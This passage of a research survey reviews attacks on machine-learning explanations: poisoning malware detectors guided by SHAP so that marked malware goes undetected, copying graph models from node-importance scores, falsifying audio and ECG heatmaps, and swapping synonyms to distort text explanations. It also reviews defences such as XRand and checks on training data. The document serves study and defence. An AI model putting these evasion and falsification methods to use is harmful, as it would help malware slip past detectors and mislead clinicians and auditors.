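An attacker can train a substitute detector and explain that instead. Detectors trained on similar data tend to rely on similar features, so an explanation of the substitute is a reasonable guide to the real one. An attacker with too little data can also query the real detector and train the substitute on its responses, as in the attacks on commercial prediction services. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment on security data in which this kind of copying worked better with counterfactuals than with predictions alone.

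An attacker can also calculate SHAP values from the real detector's outputs. Many detectors run on customers' computers, so the attacker may be able to buy the product and test files where no one can monitor the queries.

Severi and colleagues tested both approaches. All the figures below are for boosted trees with 1% of the training data poisoned.

| How the attacker gets explanations | Features they can change | Marked malware still detected |
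|---|---|---|
| From the real detector, with full access | Any | 2.8% |
| From a substitute (a neural network) | Any | About 18% |
| By querying the real detector | The 17 editable ones | 44.6% |
| From a substitute | The 17 editable ones | 54.5% |
| From a substitute trained on a fifth of the data, with a pattern that blends in | The 17 editable ones | About 89% |

The attackers also differ in pattern size and strategy, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. It shows that an attacker who never sees an official explanation can still cause a detector to miss almost half of the marked malware. Secrecy makes the attack harder, because calculating SHAP values from queries alone takes a lot of computing time.

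All of these attackers knew which features the detector uses, which Severi and colleagues name as a limitation. A company might therefore gain more from keeping its list of features secret than from hiding the explanations. The list is hard to keep fully secret, since anyone who knows the format of Windows programs can guess many of the features.

### Randomised explanations

Nguyen and colleagues designed XRand for companies that want to give customers explanations. It hides the features an attacker would most want to know. It finds the features that most strongly indicate harmless software across the company's data and randomly swaps some of them with lower-ranked ones. It then changes each file's explanation only as much as needed to match the new order.

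XRand draws the random exchanges once and keeps them, so an attacker can't average them out over many queries, as they could if each reply had fresh noise.

The strength of the protection depends on a privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more exchanges. Nguyen and colleagues' formulas imply that each top feature keeps its place with a probability of at most

e^ε / (e^ε + τ),

where ε is the part of the budget spent on that feature and τ is the number of lower-ranked features it could change places with. In the experiment that reduced the attack's success to 10.2%, τ was 50 and the total budget was 1. If the budget is split evenly among ten features, ε is 0.1 and each feature has only about a 2% chance of keeping its place. On a neural network, a total budget of 10 was enough to bring the attack's success down to 5.3%.

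Nguyen and colleagues report that the explanations remained faithful. They erased the top 20% of features in each explanation and found that the detector's output changed about as much as with the original SHAP values. But 20% of 2,351 features is about 470, and the exchanges take place among the top 60 or so. Most of the exchanged features were probably still erased, so the test could hardly detect the difference.

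An analyst who reads only the first ten features on the list might well notice it, since nearly all the main signs of harmless software could be wrong. A company could give customers randomised explanations and keep the exact ones for its own analysts, but this would not stop an attacker who uses a substitute model. Nguyen and colleagues' main experiments do not cover that case.

### Checks on training data

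Defenders can also look for the poisoned files before training. Checking the labels doesn't help, because the files really are harmless. Severi and colleagues tried three other methods. An isolation forest picks out files that are easy to separate from the rest. Clustering is a way to detect files that are too similar to one another. Spectral signatures are a way to detect files that stand out along the main direction in which the data varies.

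The table shows the share of marked malware that the boosted trees detected after each check. The number in brackets is how many of the 6,000 poisoned files the check removed. The attacker could use only the 17 editable features.

| Check | Unusual pattern | Pattern that blends in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 83.2% |
| Isolation forest | 99.2% (6,000) | 83.7% (204) |
| Clustering | 70.6% (3,372) | 84.3% (1,607) |
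| Spectral signatures | 66.8% (961) | 79.3% (328) |

The isolation forest removed every file with the unusual pattern, but it also discarded 11,480 of about 300,000 genuine harmless files. Clustering discarded about a third of them. A company needs those files because a detector trained on too few kinds of harmless software may raise more false alarms.

The isolation forest worked only because the defenders first narrowed the data to the 32 most important features. With all 2,351 features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. Defenders therefore also benefit from knowing which features the detector relies on, and they can calculate this from the real model.

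None of the checks found most of the files whose pattern blends in. Severi and colleagues conclude that this version is very hard to defend against. Spectral signatures did raise the neural network's detection rate from 84.6% to 96.9%, but they also discarded 45,000 harmless files.

Blending in also made the attack much weaker here. Before any check, the boosted trees still caught 83.2% of the malware with this pattern. This seems to be because the attacker could edit only a few features. An attacker who could choose any 16 of the 2,351 features reduced detection to 0.06% with a pattern of the same kind. Better tools for changing files without breaking them would therefore make this attack more dangerous, even if the detectors and their explanations stayed the same.

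## Evidence across methods and data types

Most of the attacks described so far used images or tabular data, including the features of malware files. Surveys that compare many attacks show the same concentration. Where they list no attack on a combination of explanation method and data type, the attack may be difficult, or nobody may have tried it.

### Gaps in the literature up to March 2024

Pachl and colleagues reviewed more than 70 publications and sorted the attacks by data type, kind of explanation and goal. The table shows how many studies they list for each data type and goal. A study with two goals counts under both.

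| Data | Falsify the explanation | Change the prediction | Copy the model | Detect training records | Recover data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 22 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Text and numerical tables | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Graphs | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audio and other time series | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the 20 combinations are empty. Pachl and colleagues also list no attack that involves counterfactuals for images, and none that uses counterfactuals to recover data. They group text with numerical tables, which hides another gap, since they found no attempt to recover a text from its explanation.

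Some gaps come from how the studies were sorted. Shokri and colleagues' membership inference attack appears only under images, where it failed, and not under tabular data, where it sometimes worked. Luo and colleagues' attack appears under global explanations, although it decodes reports about individual people.

Researchers have since filled several of the real gaps. Hamdache and colleagues used counterfactuals to detect training images, Ezzeddine and colleagues did the same for brainwave readings, and an attack described below copies graph models. This suggests the gaps existed mainly because few people had tried those combinations. But failed attacks are harder to publish, so the published results probably make untested combinations look riskier than they are.

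Baniecki and Biecek list 25 attack studies, of which 14 use images, 13 use tables and one uses text (three use both images and tables). Nine of the 14 image studies use ImageNet. Baniecki and Biecek add that attackers have concentrated on the oldest and most popular explainers, such as SHAP and Grad-CAM. The number of published attacks on SHAP is therefore poor evidence that SHAP is weaker than a newer method.

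Research on defensive uses is also uneven. *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) examined over 300 papers and classified 75 of them. In 58%, the explanations were meant for people who use a model, such as security analysts, but the evaluation included user studies in only 14% of cases. The 75 papers were chosen to represent each problem area, so these percentages partly reflect the selection.

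### Six uses for an explanation

Baniecki and Biecek sort attacks by what the attacker changes, which helps an auditor check the data, the model and the explanation in turn. As an example of changing only the explanation, they cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who wrote different sets of rules to describe the same model of bail decisions. The rules matched the model well, but people trusted the model less when the rules mentioned race or gender.

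This scheme does not easily fit attackers who only read explanations. In Baniecki and Biecek's table, the column for what the attacker changes has a dash for the two membership-inference studies.

Oksuz and colleagues review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, leaving out attacks that only falsify them. The attacks copy models in 13 studies, detect training records in nine and recover data in four, with one study counted twice. The review distinguishes six ways an attacker can use an explanation.

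| Use | What the attacker gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient oracle | The model's slope at a chosen point | Reading a linear model's weights from one reply |
| Boundary locator | A point where the decision changes | Copying a decision tree from counterfactuals |
| Query guide | The features worth varying next | Using LIME to choose the next record to submit |
| Training target for a copy | A second answer for the copy to match | Training a copy on heatmaps as well as labels |
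| Membership statistic | A number that tends to differ for training records | The distance to a counterfactual |
| Inverse representation | An encoded version of the input | Decoding a stolen SHAP report |

An explanation that is very useful for one purpose can be useless for another. The toy lender's gradient, for example, reveals the model but nothing about the applicant. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no family of explanations is unsafe in every case, and that the risk depends on what the attacker wants, what they already know and how they get the explanation.

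Counterfactuals appear in eight of the 25 studies, and SHAP and gradients in six each. These counts don't measure how dangerous each method is. All eight counterfactual studies use tabular data, while most gradient studies use images, so comparing the two methods largely means comparing two data types. None of the 25 studies uses text or audio.

Explanations of whole models are also rare in the review. One exception is a study by Naretto and colleagues, who found that a simple substitute model, published to explain a larger one, can reveal more about the training records than the larger model does.

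### Copying a model of molecules

A graph consists of nodes and the connections between them, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule. A graph neural network repeatedly combines each node's data with that of its neighbours, then makes a prediction, such as whether a molecule is toxic. An explanation usually scores each node's importance to the prediction.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, use these scores to copy such a network. Their attack, EGSteal, trains a copy to make the same predictions and to rank the nodes in the same order. Whenever the original ranks node i above node j, the copy incurs the penalty

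−log σ(Eᵢ − Eⱼ),

where Eᵢ and Eⱼ are the copy's own scores for the two nodes and σ is the logistic curve. If the copy gives them scores of 2 and 0, the penalty is 0.13. If it gives them 0 and 2, the penalty is 2.13. Using only the order avoids the problem that different explainers score on different scales.

The attack also saves queries by turning each reply from the service into several training examples. It creates the extra examples by removing some of the nodes that the explanation ranks lowest, or changing their connections, on the assumption that the prediction stays the same.

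On NCI109, a set of molecules, the copy agreed with the original on 86.0% of test molecules, compared with 74.4% for a copy trained on predictions alone. The study is usually cited for this gain of 11.59 percentage points. The strongest alternative, an older attack that used no explanations, reached 76.7%, which reduces the gain to about nine points. An adaptation of Milli and colleagues' gradient-matching attack used explanations but reached only 75.7%, so how an attacker uses explanations can matter as much as having them.

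The advantage was smaller or absent on some other data. On molecules tested against HIV, EGSteal's fidelity was 95.5%, while an older attack reached 97.6%. Few of these molecules are active, so a copy can reach high fidelity by almost always predicting "inactive". EGSteal was ahead on AUC, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, with 66.0% against 62.7% for the best of the others.

Ma and colleagues ran the same attack on NCI109 with five explainers.

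| Explainer on the original model | Gain in fidelity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Graph-CAM | 11.59 |
| Grad-CAM | 11.03 |
| Gradient | 4.10 |
| PGExplainer | 3.59 |
| GNNExplainer | 3.35 |

The copy always computes its own scores with Graph-CAM, so it can most easily match explanations from Graph-CAM and the closely related Grad-CAM, as Ma and colleagues suggest. The results therefore do not show that Graph-CAM leaks three times as much as GNNExplainer. A copy built around GNNExplainer might produce a different ranking.

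### Sounds that hide a changed heatmap

Audio classifiers often work on a spectrogram, an image that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. An attacker can falsify the explanation heatmap for a spectrogram much as they would for an X-ray, but has to keep listeners from hearing the change.

Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, attacked three detectors of AI-generated songs. Their method uses masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one close to it in frequency. It searches for added noise that changes the explanation heatmap as much as possible, with penalties for exceeding the masking threshold and for changing the detector's classification.

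In a test on 100 recordings, the attack distorted the heatmaps from both Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. The results for sound quality are mixed. On PESQ, which has a maximum score of 4.5, the altered recordings had medians between 3.8 and 4.4, while a standard attack that did not account for human hearing scored about 2.8. On PEAQ, the altered recordings for two of the three detectors had medians of −2.0 and −2.6. A PEAQ score of −2 normally means that listeners can hear the change and find it slightly annoying. The study used no human listeners, so it's too early to call the noise inaudible.

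Kitłowski and colleagues found rock and electronic music easier to attack than classical and acoustic music, probably because dense sound masks more noise. Of their two attention-based detectors, one was the easiest to attack and the other the hardest. This only partly supports their conclusion that detectors built on attention, the mechanism used in transformers, are more vulnerable than convolutional ones.

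### A wrong diagnosis with a plausible reason

The best recent test on sensor data is an attack on classifiers of time series such as heart traces (ECGs). In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) change the prediction and control the explanation at the same time. In their example, a classifier correctly labels a trace normal. After the attack, it labels the trace abnormal, and the explanation highlights a short stretch that the attacker chose in advance.

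The usual way to fool a classifier is to change every reading slightly, but this tends to spoil the explanation. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the importance assigned outside the chosen stretch is at least

c · ε · (d − m),

where ε is the size of the change, d the number of readings, m the number in the chosen stretch and c a constant. Suppose a trace has 1,000 readings and the attacker wants the explanation to highlight 50 of them. If each of the other 950 gets an importance of only 0.002, together they get 1.9, and the explanation looks smeared across the whole trace. A cardiologist would expect it to point to a particular beat.

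The attack first finds a few short, connected stretches of the signal that strongly affect the outputs of both the classifier and the explainer. It then alters the frequencies within those stretches, which changes the signal's shape smoothly instead of adding scattered noise. The attack reportedly worked across several datasets and explainers. It requires full knowledge of the classifier and the explainer, so a hospital's supplier or an insider could carry it out much more easily than a patient.

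Monitoring software sometimes treats a stable explanation as a sign that nobody has tampered with the input. This attack defeats that check because it changes the diagnosis while keeping the explanation plausible.

### Swapping words

Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the attack in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) replaces whole words with near-synonyms. It first hides each word in turn and records how much the explanation changes. Then, starting with the most influential words, it tries up to 15 replacements of the same part of speech for each word and keeps the one that changes the explanation most without changing the predicted class. The attack needs only the model's outputs and explanations.

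One study tested a synonym-substitution attack on saliency maps, integrated gradients and attention weights, using five text datasets that included news and film reviews. For every model and explanation method, the attack lowered the correlation between the original and new explanations far more than random synonyms did. In one film review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" reduced the correlation to 0.18.

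Some replacements change the meaning of the text. In a news story about an American base in Romania, the program changed "Rumsfeld" to "Clinton". The classifier still labeled the story as world news, but a reader would notice that it now concerned a different politician. When the meaning changes, a different explanation may be correct.

There is some evidence that falsified explanations of text can mislead people. Baniecki and Biecek describe an experiment by Schneider and colleagues in which 140 participants gave 3,500 answers about whether a model had judged the sentiment of a film review correctly. Manipulated explanations deceived many of the participants.

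### Stability in language models

Recent work on language models mostly tests whether explanations remain stable under ordinary changes to a text, with no attacker involved. The results depend heavily on the explanation method and the type of change.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added one trivial token (a word or piece of a word) to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important tokens before and after. The overlap, measured as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If each set had ten tokens, a value of 0.45 would mean that about six stayed the same. These models are old, and ten prompts are too few to rank them.

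Another method, RISE, did better under a larger change. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that RISE explanations kept 86% of their five top-ranked items when the prompt was paraphrased, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The two studies used different models and measures, so the explainers may not be the only cause of the gap.

Smaller text classifiers show a modest effect. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), paraphrasing film reviews lowered a SHAP-based stability score for BERT, an early transformer, from 0.110 to 0.095. The explanations became less stable even where the label stayed the same.

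An explanation can also change while the text stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares five copies of a small language model, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. For 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, the copies did not reliably agree on which word was more important. The paper measures importance by attention and describes this result as preliminary.

Some researchers explain language models through learned features instead of words. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, each active on only a few inputs. A second language model reads the ten passages that activate a feature most and writes a short description of it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that the quality scores of such descriptions vary mainly with choices in this process. Rewording a description had little effect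 on its score, but the study cautions that this result may overstate how stable the scores are, because the models that reword and score the descriptions may share biases. The study reworded the descriptions, not the passages, so it does not show how the features respond to small changes in a text.

All these figures are averages over changes that nobody chose for their effect. An attacker could try many paraphrases and keep the most damaging one, as Ivankay and colleagues' program does with synonyms, so explanations are probably less secure than these tests suggest.

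### Whether an attack on one explainer fools another

An attacker doesn't always know which explainer a victim uses. Ivankay and colleagues altered texts to fool one explainer on one model, then tested the same texts on other models and explainers. The altered texts still changed the explanations more than random synonyms did. With about a tenth of the words replaced, the correlation between the explanations of the original and altered texts was in some cases about 0.4 lower. But the altered texts changed the explanations much less than texts made for the model and explainer being tested.

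They also compiled lists of the replacements that worked most often, such as "cinematographic" for "movie". An attacker can apply such a list without querying the model. This was again less effective than a tailored attack but better than chance.

One defence relies on the limited transfer of attacks between explainers. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) proposes averaging the heatmaps from several explainers. If an attacker falsifies one of four heatmaps and the others stay the same, three quarters of the average still comes from genuine heatmaps. Noppel's attack on three methods at once shows that this defence is weak against an attacker who knows which explainers are averaged.

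Averaging explanations helps less when the attacker controls the model. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) notes that when Heo and colleagues changed a network's weights, the false explanations carried over to every explainer they considered. Slack and colleagues also controlled the model, but their models that fooled LIME did not fool SHAP.

The difference probably depends on how much the explainers have in common. Heo and colleagues targeted methods that all rely on the network's gradients, so one change could affect them all. LIME and SHAP create different artificial records, and a detector trained to recognise one kind may miss the other. An auditor who wants a second opinion should choose an explainer that works differently. For example, a gradient map and integrated gradients are more likely to fail together than a gradient map and a test that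 deletes parts of the input.
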